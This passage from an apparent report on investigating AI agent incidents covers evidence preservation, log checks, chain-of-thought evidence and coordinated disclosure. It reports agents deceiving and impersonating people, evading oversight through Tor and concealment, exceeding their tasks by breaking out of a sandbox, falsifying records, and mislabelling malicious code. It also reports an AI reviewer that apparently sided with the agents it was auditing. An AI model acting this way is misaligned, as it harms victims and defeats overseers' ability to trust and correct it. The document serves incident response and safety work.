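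METR's scales also leave out some serious accidents. The agent in the freight example made an honest mistake, so it would score low for deception no matter how much it disrupted the warehouse. It might also score low for overreach if it thought it was allowed to use the password.

### Ranking a near miss

The case of AISI's agent proposing malicious code on GitHub shows how the four measures work together. The agent researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. The maintainer refused, so the attack on the project's users was a near miss. The episode still counts as an incident because the fake accounts and messages were unauthorized actions.

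*Actual harm* was low. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although the maintainer had to deal with the approaches and GitHub had to help remove what the agent left behind.

*Potential harm* was high because the project was in public use, and approved code could have reached anyone who installed it. AISI describes the margin in several of its cases as narrow because it depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

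The *Overreach* incident was probably in the middle tiers. AISI had permitted internet access, and the agent did not try to break out of its sandbox. But it used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions, and it impersonated people, which was well outside the task. The main uncertainty is whether it acted "knowingly", since AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its actions were real.

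*Concealment* was also serious. When someone challenged the proposed code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. But it was hiding from the maintainer, and AISI could still see what it had done in its transcript. The Tor connection even exposed it. The concealment therefore probably falls below the top severity tier.

It makes more sense to report the four scores separately and use the highest to decide how thoroughly to investigate. Averaging them would rate this incident as middling, which seems wrong when only one person's decision stopped the agent from spreading malicious code.

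### Where to set the threshold

A low threshold could bring the many trivial reports that the Frontier Model Forum fears. Parekh (2026), citing Axios, wrote in *AI* in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes. Ordinary use could produce many more. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covered 8,600 real coding transcripts and found that in 1.9% of sessions from a public dataset, the agent had severely weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. At that rate, a company running 100,000 sessions a day would have about 1,900 such cases to look into daily.

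A threshold that is too high excludes incidents that could serve as warnings. The wiki posts involved no break-in and caused no obvious harm, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that they do not fit neatly into any of the European reporting categories. Yet Nolan found that the events closely paralleled those that led to the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had published the case when it first learned of it, other developers could have checked their own agents for the same behavior.

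A company can set a lower threshold for recording a case than for investigating it. It could log minor cases automatically, have people read a random sample, and fully investigate only cases that score high on at least one of the four measures. Someone would still need to check whether minor cases repeat. The first note on OpenAI's package server would have scored low on all four measures, and it mattered only because others followed.

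## Preserving and checking the evidence of what an agent did

Some records of an agent incident exist only while the agent is running, and staff rushing to stop it can accidentally destroy others. Each organization therefore has to preserve its records within hours, usually before anyone knows which ones matter. Investigators can then check how complete the records are, whether anyone could have altered them, and whether they match records held elsewhere.

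### What to freeze first

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and operators keep every input and output of the model and the software around it. Each entry should have a timestamp and identifiers for the session, the user and the model version. For each tool, they recommend recording what the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, any errors, and how the agent got access, for example with a user's password or through an account the agent created. The record should also include the tool's state before, during and after the agent used it.

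Pustozerova and colleagues add items that matter when an agent works with other agents or may have been tampered with. One is the agent's memory, the notes it saves and reloads in later runs. A version number is enough if the agent can only read its memory, but the operator needs a full copy if the agent can also write to it. They also want records of who or what started the task, whose identity the agent used for each tool call, and how much it did without human approval. What an agent was allowed to do can differ from what it did, so both need to be recorded.

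The table arranges the main items roughly by how quickly they can disappear.

| What to freeze | Who usually has to do it | Why it is urgent |
|---|---|---|
| The running agent's working text, memory and temporary files | Operator | They can vanish when the run ends or the machine restarts |
| Access and network logs, changed data, and any files the agent left | Affected organization | Repairs can overwrite them |
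| Permissions and credentials as they stood during the run | Operator | Staff change them to contain the incident |
| Tool-call logs, tool versions and error logs | Operator and suppliers | Software updates and routine deletion |
| Transcripts, including the chain of thought | Developer, and the operator for its own copy | Routine deletion, if anyone stored them at all |
| Exact model version, settings, system instructions (the standing instructions given to the model) and change logs | Developer and operator | The developer may update or retire the model |

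Containing an agent can conflict with preserving evidence of what it did. Switching off a machine erases its working memory, but leaving it running may let the agent continue. A responder can often avoid the choice by cutting the machine's network connection, pausing it, and then copying its memory and disk. If the agent is still doing damage and these steps would take too long, stopping it has to come first.

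OpenAI's responders preserved the package server's storage on 5 July, but the switch to a new server the next day erased the live message board. METR saw only one transcript from before that date. For the period from 26 June to 6 July, it relied on OpenAI's assurance that it was not missing any critical steps.

The model itself is also evidence. After the intrusion, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal research model that had driven most of the attack. That was a sensible precaution, but METR could not question the model, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not either. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour in similar situations. The developer therefore needs to keep a working copy, along with the settings and tools needed to run it safely.

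How long to keep ordinary records is harder to decide. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. They suggested a default period that a company can extend once an investigation begins, and longer storage for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend a user's money.

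Thirty days looks too short a time to keep agents' logs, given that one of the incidents in Anthropic's own tests went unnoticed from January to August. Pustozerova and colleagues note that EU law requires some logs to be kept for at least six months, and warn that even this period could end before anyone recognizes a slow attack.

Complete logs contain personal data and trade secrets, so keeping them for longer increases the risk of exposing that information. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish what an organization needs to log from what it should disclose. A company can seal a complete copy on the first day and decide later who may see which parts.

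### Matching clocks and identifiers

Combining two organizations' logs requires converting their timestamps to a common clock. Suppose the connector in the freight example recorded the agent's login to the warehouse at 02:14:10, while the warehouse recorded the same login at 02:16:40. The warehouse's clock is two and a half minutes ahead of the connector's. If the warehouse's log shows an employee editing a booking at 02:15:30, the edit appears to come after the login time in the connector's log. On the connector's clock, the edit happened at 02:13:00, before the login, so the agent could have seen the edited booking.

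One event recorded in both logs is enough to estimate the gap between their clocks, but investigators need a second one, late in the incident, to tell whether the gap was changing. They should convert all times to UTC and keep the original times beside the corrected ones so that others can check the arithmetic.

The transcripts METR received gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times in the time available. METR therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by checking the date on its computer. It estimated the times in between by assuming the steps were evenly spaced.

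To test the method, METR hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 trials, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes, figures that also appear in Redwood Research's copy of the report. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours. The test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and a time is easy to estimate when a neighbour is close.

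METR then asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. An agent had seen the time at ten of these, and METR's times for them were right to within a few seconds. METR's times for the other ten were estimates, which were right to within a few minutes. If a tenth of all such estimates were further off, a sample of ten could still quite easily include none of them. Together, the two tests show that the times are accurate enough to order events hours apart, but not to tell which of two agents acted first within the same few minutes.

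Identifiers need matching as well as clocks. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, use the term "broken attribution chain" for a case in which organizations each have logs but cannot join them. They recommend three remedies:

- an identity for each agent that anyone dealing with it can trace to the organization responsible
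- a shared log in which any later alteration would be visible
- a digital signature from each organization on the records of its own agents' actions

Organizations have to agree on these remedies before an incident, which the companies in the July intrusion had not done. Without an agreement, investigators have to use whatever appears in both sets of logs, such as a credential, a network address or an identical file. This is how OpenAI and Hugging Face made their connection.

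The names on the message board also did not reliably identify the agents. Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name. At first, METR could not tell whether each name belonged to the same agent throughout. It became confident that most did only after tracing messages back to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them.

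### Completeness

Completeness is the share of events that the records contain. Measuring it requires a second list of events to compare the records against. METR used the message board as that list, picking messages at random and searching the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. If no transcripts were missing or cut short, the search would show which agent wrote each message.

METR's first set of transcripts failed this test badly. OpenAI had chosen about 285 of them by searching for signs of the known steps in the intrusion. METR sampled 100 messages, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and could trace only three of those to their authors. OpenAI later traced six of the 15, then repeated the exercise with 2,000 random messages. About 300 were clearly about the attack, and OpenAI traced 25% of those. Allowing for some missed matches, it estimated that the set held roughly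 30% of the activity.

The missing transcripts also led to mistakes. METR had read "PHASEONE" in the messages as a phase of the agents' project. With more transcripts, it found that this was usually the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others.

In mid-August, OpenAI supplied a set chosen by a simpler rule. It included all 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the text agents used to address the main board. Combined with the earlier set, this gave METR about 1,300 transcripts.

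METR sampled another 100 messages. It found the exact action that had written 93 of them, and for six more it found the agent but not the action. Only one message had no known author. (The rows in METR's appendix add up to 101, so it may have counted one message twice, but this makes little difference.)

A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty, so the 95% confidence intervals below give a range of plausible values for the true share. They use Wilson's method, which works well for percentages close to 0 or 100.

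| Transcripts | Messages sampled | Traced | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 285, METR's test | 15 about the attack | 3 to their author | 20% | 7% to 45% |
| About 285, OpenAI's test | About 300 about the attack | About 75 to their author | 25% | 20% to 30% |
| About 1,300 | 100 of any kind except files | 93 to the exact action | 93% | 86% to 97% |
| About 1,300 | The same 100 | 99 to their author | 99% | 95% to almost 100% |

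METR concluded that the agents in its final set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of that activity. Both are reasonable best estimates, but the sample alone does not rule out that up to 14% of the messages came from actions missing from the transcripts.

METR could explain most of the gaps. Some transcripts ended early, and three of the sampled messages appeared between 30 minutes and about three and a half hours after the sending agent's transcript stopped. Other transcripts were missing a stretch in the middle because the agent's machine had reset to an earlier state. The resets also wiped the agent's memory of that stretch, and one agent was puzzled to find messages it did not remember sending. METR used a separate method to estimate that resets had removed 3% to 4% of the activity from its records.

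However, the test measures only how much of the *board* the transcripts cover, so it could not detect an agent that joined the attack without using the board. Agents also left messages elsewhere on the package server and shared files through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board carried at least 95% of the messages sent through the server. METR thought this estimate was consistent with what it had seen but did not check it carefully.

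Most incidents have no message board, but investigators can usually compare the log with some other list. The warehouse knows it lost 400 bookings. If the freight company's log contains only 372 deletions, 7% are missing, and someone needs to find out whether the log has a gap or a person deleted the rest.

### Integrity

To check a record's integrity, an investigator asks who could have changed it between the event and when someone made a secure copy. In an agent incident, this may include the agent itself.

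OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. METR found agents trying to edit or delete messages, but none that succeeded. But by 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the machines that ran the board, and METR had no transcripts from those last days. It judged significant changes unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to make them, but could not rule them out. A copy made on 13 July would have avoided most of this doubt.

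METR found that agents had falsified some records in about 7% of the transcripts. As far as it could see, these falsifications were all small, obvious tests. It found no sign of more ambitious falsification but could not rule it out, since a successful attempt might leave no evidence.

People can alter records too. OpenAI assured METR that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. But METR could not retrieve data from OpenAI's systems itself, so OpenAI selected and supplied all the evidence about its own agents. This was probably unavoidable at short notice, but confidence in the integrity of the evidence depends partly on OpenAI's word.

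Digital fingerprints could reduce this dependence with little effort. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. On the first day, the developer could calculate the fingerprints of its logs and send them to the affected organization or a trusted third party without revealing the logs' contents. If an investigator later received the files, anyone could confirm that they had not changed since.

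Fingerprints do not help if the records were false from the start. Reid and colleagues make a similar point about signatures, which show that an organization has vouched for a record but do not prove that the action took place. To confirm that it did, investigators need a record from a party other than that organization.

### Corroboration

Corroboration is most useful when the two records come from separate systems that no single agent or company controls. Hugging Face's records show that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI's transcripts from that day, which were kept separately, are consistent with this. Agents noticed that their Hugging Face credentials had stopped working, and one reported it on the message board.

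The overall pattern of activity also partly matches. noze gives the number of actions Hugging Face recovered for each day: 3,779 on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. METR found that traffic on the message board also peaked on 11 July.

The figures for 12 July are harder to reconcile. METR found that many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 that morning. Yet Hugging Face's count for that day is the second highest of the five daily counts. Most of the actions may have come in the first hour and a half, or the remaining agents may have been busier than METR realized. Comparing the two sets of records hour by hour would probably show which explanation is right.

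Agreement is weaker evidence when the sources are not independent. METR relied on Hugging Face's and OpenAI's timelines for some technical details of the break-in, so those parts of its report do not confirm the timelines. Hugging Face's timeline, as Schneier quotes it, rests on logs from the agents' outside base. The agents fully controlled that base and could have changed the logs. There is no evidence that they did, but the logs from Hugging Face's own servers are a useful check.

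### The chain of thought as evidence

The chain of thought is often the only direct evidence of what an agent was trying to do. In its chain of thought, one of the agents at OpenAI called the attack "outside intended scope" and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Investigators could not have learned from the network logs that the agent knew it was exceeding its task.

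Investigators can also use an agent's reasoning to detect when it has described its actions falsely. One agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described it as temporary diagnostics. Hugging Face could see both the change and its description, but not the agent's reasoning. METR could see the reasoning, and also searched for agents that had thought about warning a human. It found between three and six, none of which acted on the idea.

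Researchers knew before the intrusion that this evidence has limits. Ezell and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who showed that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process behind its answer. They also cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that models that cheated on their tasks often wrote about it first. But when developers put strong pressure on the reasoning, for example by penalizing any mention of cheating, a model could learn to hide its intentions and cheat anyway.

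An investigator therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model. According to METR, OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought, which makes the July reasoning more credible. It is also more credible because the agents wrote openly about breaking the rules, so they were evidently not writing to impress a reader. METR also looked for evidence that agents planned to manipulate their own reasoning to fool the test's scorer, and found none.

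A model's written reasoning can mislead investigators even when it is sincere. Anthropic's monitor missed most of Mythos 5's attack when it could read the model's claims that the targets were simulated, and an investigator who relied on the text alone might make the same mistake. Pustozerova and colleagues note that an attacker may also target the reasoning itself, in which case the text could reflect the attacker's instructions more than the model's habits.

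Even honest reasoning can be hard to understand. The July agents wrote in shorthand, and METR marked several phrases it could not interpret.

The safest approach is to check an agent's chain of thought against its actions, as investigators would check a witness statement. If an agent writes that it believes a password is its own and then tries to conceal that it used the password, the actions are stronger evidence than the text. If it writes that it will search for a test's scoring code and then does so, the actions corroborate the text. A lack of incriminating text is weak evidence that the agent did nothing wrong, especially if the operator has only a summary or the developer trained the model to avoid such text.

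### Using AI to read the evidence

METR had AI agents do most of the reading because there was too much for people to read. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were several million tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). Even at one million tokens each, the transcripts would contain about a billion words, which would take one person more than 20 years to read at eight hours a day.

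Hugging Face, the affected organization, had a similar problem. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the 17,600 actions there failed, but Hugging Face still had to sort them from the ones that mattered. It relied largely on AI for this too.

METR spent about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI using GPT-5.6 Sol to search the full set of transcripts. It ran 12 searches, each for one type of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or evading security checks. The model flagged relevant passages and rated their importance. Other AI agents then read the best examples and wrote up their conclusions, and METR's researchers checked what they could.

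The AI agents made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for agents that had considered warning a human returned ten cases, but four to seven were false alarms. Missed cases are harder to count, but METR knows of some, including the falsified records, which an early search for deception overlooked entirely.

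The AI agents also produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which often made the important findings hard to spot. METR did not have time to read much of the output from several searches. It believes careful human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation could not have been done in the time available without AI.

METR was also asking GPT-5.6 Sol to report on the conduct of its own copies, because some of the agents in the attack had run on that model. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When it wrote up the malicious change labelled as diagnostics, it did not make clear that the label was deceptive. A second AI agent that reviewed the case suggested that the first may have *overstated* the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

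METR saw no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed. METR also worried that reading about agents colluding might encourage the model to collude too. The findings that the agents behaved badly are fairly reliable, because the model had no apparent reason to invent them and people could check the quoted passages. Findings that something was rare or absent, such as attempts to deceive humans, are less reliable, because any bias would probably lead the model to underreport bad behavior.

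Using another company's model would reduce the problem, but the developer would have to send its most sensitive records to a competitor. An open-weight model running on the developer's own machines would avoid that, although it might be less capable. Whichever model they choose, investigators can test it by adding known examples to the data and counting how many it finds. They should also have people read a random sample of the passages it did not flag, because checking only the flagged ones would miss anything the model overlooked.

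### Grading the evidence

An incident report will contain findings of very different strength, and readers need to be able to tell them apart. The scale below combines the three checks and is not a published forensic standard. It grades each finding separately because the same transcript can be strong evidence of an action and weak evidence of a motive.

| Grade | What supports the finding | Example from the July intrusion |
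|---|---|---|
| Strong | Records from separate organizations agree, and the agent is unlikely to have altered both | The agents lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July |
| Good | One organization's records, which an outsider has tested for completeness and integrity | About 1,200 agents used the main message board |
| Limited | One organization's records without an outside test, or reasoning that matches recorded actions | Agents gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster on 19 July |
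| Weak | Reasoning with no matching action, or an AI-written summary that people have not fully checked | The agents rarely tried to hide from humans |
| Statement only | An organization's account, with no records that outsiders can examine | OpenAI's leaders did not understand the message board's significance in early July |

A finding with a low grade may still be true. OpenAI's account of what its leaders knew may be entirely accurate, and it is more believable because it is unflattering. Other investigators can tell from the grade what they would need to see to confirm a finding.

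Some findings fall between grades. METR concluded that most of the agents wanted to understand the scorer. This conclusion draws on the reasoning, messages and actions of hundreds of agents, which would make it good evidence. But AI did most of the reading, so "limited" may be fairer until someone repeats the analysis with a different model.

When records conflict, investigators can often give a broad finding a higher grade than a precise one. For example, the two companies give times that are hours apart for the takeover of the agents' outside base. Their records, together with METR's transcripts, are still strong evidence that it happened on the morning of 9 July, but the exact time would rate no higher than "limited" until investigators had compared the original logs.

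## Notifying affected organizations and coordinating fixes

An organization that finds signs of an agent incident often has to warn others before it knows how strong its evidence is. Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) have long dealt with a similar problem in software. When a researcher finds a flaw in a widely used product, many companies may need to fix it, and warning the public too early can help attackers. A CERT can act as a trusted coordinator that passes information among the organizations involved and agrees with them on when to publish.

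### How a CERT coordinates a fix

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States is one of the best-known coordinators. When someone reports a software flaw, CERT/CC tries to confirm the details and decides whether to help. It may turn down a valid report because the flaw is minor or its staff are too busy. If it takes the case, it contacts the vendor, the company that makes or maintains the software.

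The next job is to find everyone else who needs a fix. One vendor's component may be inside many other companies' products, and other vendors may have built the same technology independently. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, warns in its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) that one vendor's published fix can reveal the same flaw in another's product. It recommends choosing a single lead when several coordinators are involved.

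Private messages between pairs of organizations soon become unmanageable, since five organizations make 10 pairs and 20 make 190. CERT/CC therefore opens a private discussion for each flaw on an online platform called VINCE and invites the reporter and the vendors. They can all see the shared messages and files, and can still write to CERT/CC privately.

The participants also agree on an embargo, a period during which they keep the flaw secret while vendors prepare fixes. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC by default publishes flaws 45 days after the initial report, even if no patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. CERT/CC considers 45 days a tough deadline for a large company, but argues that without responsible disclosure, researchers often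 feel they have to publish flaws themselves to force vendors to act.

If a vendor does not respond, CERT/CC will try to warn the companies that use the vendor's software, send the vendor a reminder and then still publish a note about the flaw. It usually shares a draft one or two weeks before publication. Each flaw gets a CVE number, which is a standard public identifier. Vendors can add statements to the published note even if they disagree with it.

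An embargo depends on trust, because the person who reported the flaw can publish at any time. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and four US, Japanese, Dutch and British partners, warns that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak. Long embargoes do not necessarily reduce the risk, since attackers may find the flaw on their own.

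To show how far recipients may pass something on, senders mark it with the Traffic Light Protocol. FIRST (2022) made version 2.0, the current one, authoritative from August 2022. It has four labels:

- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only.
- TLP:AMBER is for people who need to know at the recipient's organization and its clients. A stricter variant leaves out the clients.
- TLP:GREEN is for the recipient's wider community, but not for publication.
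- TLP:CLEAR is for anyone.

FIRST's 2020 guidelines still carry the older label TLP:WHITE, which version 2.0 replaced with TLP:CLEAR.

### OpenAI's reports to JFrog

OpenAI's dealings with JFrog followed this model fairly closely. JFrog makes the package server that OpenAI's agents broke out through. The two companies did not need an outside coordinator at first, because OpenAI knew whose software was at fault.

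The flaw OpenAI reported on 6 July was in how the server renewed access tokens, which are digital passes that prove what a user may do. An agent sent the server a genuine renewal token together with a forged administrator token. The server should have rejected the forgery because its signature was invalid, but it sent back a valid administrator token instead.

Without waiting for a patch, OpenAI removed the shared credential that the agents had started from and blocked the parts of the server that accepted the forgery, according to the company. Axios reported that OpenAI then restarted its evaluations, believing it had fixed the problem. The agents then found other flaws in the same product.

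| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents become administrators through the token flaw |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports the token flaw to JFrog |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through a separate flaw |
| 9 July | Agents use another flaw to replace a trusted file in the server's cache |
| 13 July | Agents run their own code on the server and steal the key it uses to sign tokens |
| 27 July | JFrog releases its first patch |
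| 12 August | JFrog releases a patch for 21 flaws, including the one from 9 July |

OpenAI's first public statement, on 21 July, blamed a flaw in what Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) called "internally hosted third-party software". Leaving out the product's name gave JFrog six more days before attackers knew which product to target. JFrog identified itself as the vendor on 27 July, the day it released the first patch. Willison's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) counted eight CVEs in the release notes that credited OpenAI staff. On 31 July, the Dutch national cybersecurity centre published an advisory, *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (NCSC-NL, 2026), that linked the patches to OpenAI's account of the incident.

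JFrog released the first patch 21 days after OpenAI's report and the second after 37 days, both within CERT/CC's 45-day default. However, JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases* does not identify which fix corresponds to the report of 6 July, so outsiders cannot tell how long that flaw stayed open. The flaw from 9 July is easier to trace because OpenAI gives its CVE number. JFrog patched it 34 days after the agents first used it.

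JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) states that OpenAI was running a "fully patched system" less than two days after the first security event. That can be true only of the flaws the companies knew about then, because agents got through the server again on 8 July, and one of the flaws they used had no public patch until August.

These agents found the next flaw in about two days, but a 45-day embargo depends on that taking much longer. After the first report, it would have been safer to assume that any agent able to find one unknown flaw could find another, and that blocking the first did not make the server safe to use.

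The agents could also have broken the embargo themselves. From 9 July they stored attack files, including some aimed at the package server, in an outside account. At least some of the stored files were publicly accessible, and anyone who found them could have learned about a flaw before JFrog's other customers had a patch.

JFrog has since become less open about its fixes. By mid-September, customers who run their own servers had to log in to get new releases. On 26 October, JFrog announced fixes for several serious flaws but withheld their CVE numbers to protect customers who had not yet upgraded. CISA and its partners instead recommend publishing advisories on an open web page. JFrog's caution is understandable, because attackers had exploited another critical flaw in the product within about two weeks of its 28 August patch, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog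 security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026). Nothing public connects that flaw to OpenAI's agents. But secrecy also makes it harder for an outside investigator to match a patch to an incident.

### Where agent incidents need something different

CERT procedures work well when an agent exploits a software flaw, because the vendor can fix it for every customer, but they help less when the problem is the agent's behaviour.

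The shared credential that OpenAI had given the agents also let them leave files on the server, so their first message board did not depend on a flaw. After OpenAI rebuilt the server, the agents put their messages in folder names. No patch for the token flaw would have prevented this, and it would be hard to write a CVE for creating folders. JFrog could give customers only the general advice to assume that agents will find and use anything within their reach.

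Fixing the model is harder still, because a developer can retrain it but cannot be sure that the behaviour has gone. The quickest remedy is often to stop using the model. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. OpenAI could shut the models down because they were on its own machines, but a developer cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

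Similar behaviour can also appear in models that have no code in common. Transluce, a US nonprofit, publishes cases of agent activity on the public internet on its *Incident Investigations* page. One entry covers models from three companies: MiniMax M3 and M2.7, GLM 5 and 5.2, and Grok 4.5. During benchmark tests, these models attempted an EPA registration and tried to get past checks meant to keep out bots. The investigators did not establish that any attempt to get past the checks succeeded.

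A software coordinator can often find affected products by asking who uses a faulty component. A model's behaviour may have no such component to trace, so each developer would have to test its own models. Under FIRST's guidelines, coordination is unnecessary if a flawed product has no outside users, unless a similar product might have the same flaw or the weakness is of a new kind. OpenAI's research model had no outside users, but both exceptions seem to apply to it. Other companies were also training agents to be persistent, and few people had seen hundreds of agents organize an attack.

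The people affected can also be hard to reach. A software vendor can usually contact its customers, but an agent's victims may have no connection with its developer or operator. In July, the victims included the owner of the storage account and a Modal customer whose application the agents took over. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) relayed news of additional affected services as late as 31 July. An operator may know only an account's name, while the service hosting it has the owner's address. The warning then has to go through the service, and someone should check that it arrived.

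People who do not know they were affected cannot change a password or save their logs. None of the organizations Anthropic first reached about its own incidents had noticed anything. An embargo on an agent incident should therefore cover the technical method but not the fact that someone was affected. The operator can tell each affected organization immediately and publish the details of the flaw later.

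### When nobody knows who runs the agent

All of this assumes somebody knows whose agent it was. On 11 February 2026, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, rejected a change proposed by an agent. The agent was built with OpenClaw, free software that people can run on their own computers. The agent researched the maintainer and, under its own invented persona, published a blog post attacking him.

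According to AI Investigations, a public collection of case files for people who investigate AI incidents, nobody has reliably identified who deployed the agent in this case. How far the agent acted on its own is also disputed. The operator's instructions might settle that question, but investigators don't know whom to ask for them. In the AISI case, an agent also pressured an open-source maintainer, but AISI was running the agent and had the full transcript.

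Transluce has repeatedly faced the same difficulty. It published five investigations between 23 September and 14 October, three of them on a blog by volunteers. The first found early agent activity and hacking attempts on urlquery.net, a site for checking suspicious web addresses. The second found agents that appeared to have used aggressive techniques to get public data from US and Canadian government websites.

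In a third case, agents used public web services to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner, apparently to answer a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. One agent split its code across 42 web addresses. Another entry describes what may be a new task, searching five archives of historical newspapers. Transluce lists the model and the operator as unknown in both cases. It names the models in the benchmark case, but their names do not identify who was running them.

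An agent identifier would help here, such as a code that the agent sends with each request or shows on its profile, and that a developer or hosting company can match to a customer's account. The Matplotlib maintainer could then have reported the agent without having to learn who ran it, and the company could have contacted the operator or cut off the agent.

Identifiers would probably work best for accidents, such as the one in the freight example, where the operator has no reason to hide. Agents that borrow credentials and send their traffic through other people's machines, as OpenAI's did, could easily omit their identifiers. So could someone running an open-weight model at home. Websites could restrict visitors without an identifier, but they would need a way to let ordinary people through.

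An identifier is of little use if nobody answers the report. CISA and its partners recommend that companies publish a contact address in a standard file on their website and reply within a set time, such as two or three business days. They also recommend keeping this contact separate from customer support, because a support team may overlook or undervalue a serious report. Two or three business days is too slow when an agent is still running, so AI companies need a contact who can stop an agent at any hour. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face on a Saturday, and a report sent that morning might not have been answered until Wednesday, two days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off.

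Without an identifier, a coordinator could ask all the main AI companies to search their records. CERT/CC already shares some information before publication with vendors whose products turn out not to be vulnerable. In the Matplotlib case, a coordinator could have sent each company the text of the blog post and asked whether one of its models had written it. A company would need to reply only if it found a match. The search would miss agents on open-weight models and customers who had opted out of data storage, so finding no match would not prove much.

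### Sharing among AI companies

Some of the largest AI companies already have a private channel. In March 2025, the six member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious risks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, anything they share under it must fall into one of three categories:

- *Vulnerabilities* are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a prompt that gets around them.
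- *Threats* are attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it, including information about who is behind them.
- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Members may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving their monitoring, testing their models, preparing for incidents or fixing weaknesses in their own systems. They can also use it in training, but only for safety, for instance to create examples that teach a model to avoid a known failure. These limits make it easier for a company to tell its competitors about an embarrassing problem.

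The categories only partly fit the July intrusion, because the threats category covers attacks on models and in this case models were the attackers. OpenAI could have shared information about the agents' hacking and coordination under capabilities of concern, and a warning in late May or June about the message board might have led other members to look for similar boards. But the agreement is voluntary, and the Forum has not published what its members shared about the case.

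The agreement does not include Hugging Face, JFrog, or the makers of the three model families in Transluce's benchmark case. The Forum plans to include more AI companies and is exploring ways to share with governments. It reports that the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements, but its brief does not describe any.

National CERTs can reach many organizations that the Forum cannot. The Thai and Dutch notices of 31 July both covered OpenAI's incident, one as news about escaped agents and the other as a set of software flaws to patch. CERTs could send out a warning about an agent in the same way, provided it contains something recipients can look for.

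### What to put in a first notice

A first notice should help the recipient protect itself and check its own records. It does not need to explain the cause, and waiting for an explanation would defeat its purpose. In the table, which uses the freight example, the freight company has just found its agent's login in a log.

| Part | What to include | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts | What the agent did, when, and how the sender knows | Our AI agent logged in to your booking system at 02:14 UTC by our clock. Our log shows 372 deleted bookings. |
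| Unknowns | What the sender has not established | We do not know whether the agent deleted more bookings or copied any data. |
| Indicators to search for | Accounts, network addresses, hostnames, file fingerprints and times | The account name, the address the agent connected from, and the start and end of the run |
| Contact | A named person and a number that someone answers day and night | The engineer on duty, who can stop the agent |
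| Next update | A fixed time, even if there may be no news | 18:00 UTC today |

The sender should add any urgent requests. Here, the warehouse needs to change the password and copy its logs before it restores the bookings. The freight company should also say whether it has stopped the agent.

Indicators such as hostnames deserve the most care. Publishing the hostname that helped link the July investigations could have aided other attackers or embarrassed an innocent company. But after finding the hostname, Hugging Face could have sent it to the security teams of the main AI companies under TLP:AMBER.

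A notice should never contain a working password. For a long, random access key, the sender can give the key's fingerprint instead of the key itself, and the recipient can compare it with the fingerprints of its own keys.

If the sender later finds an error in the notice, it should send the correction to everyone who received the original. For example, the freight company may find 28 more deletions, or learn that an employee made some of the 372 it reported. By then the warehouse may have passed the first figure on to its own customers.

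## Legal reporting duties and deadlines

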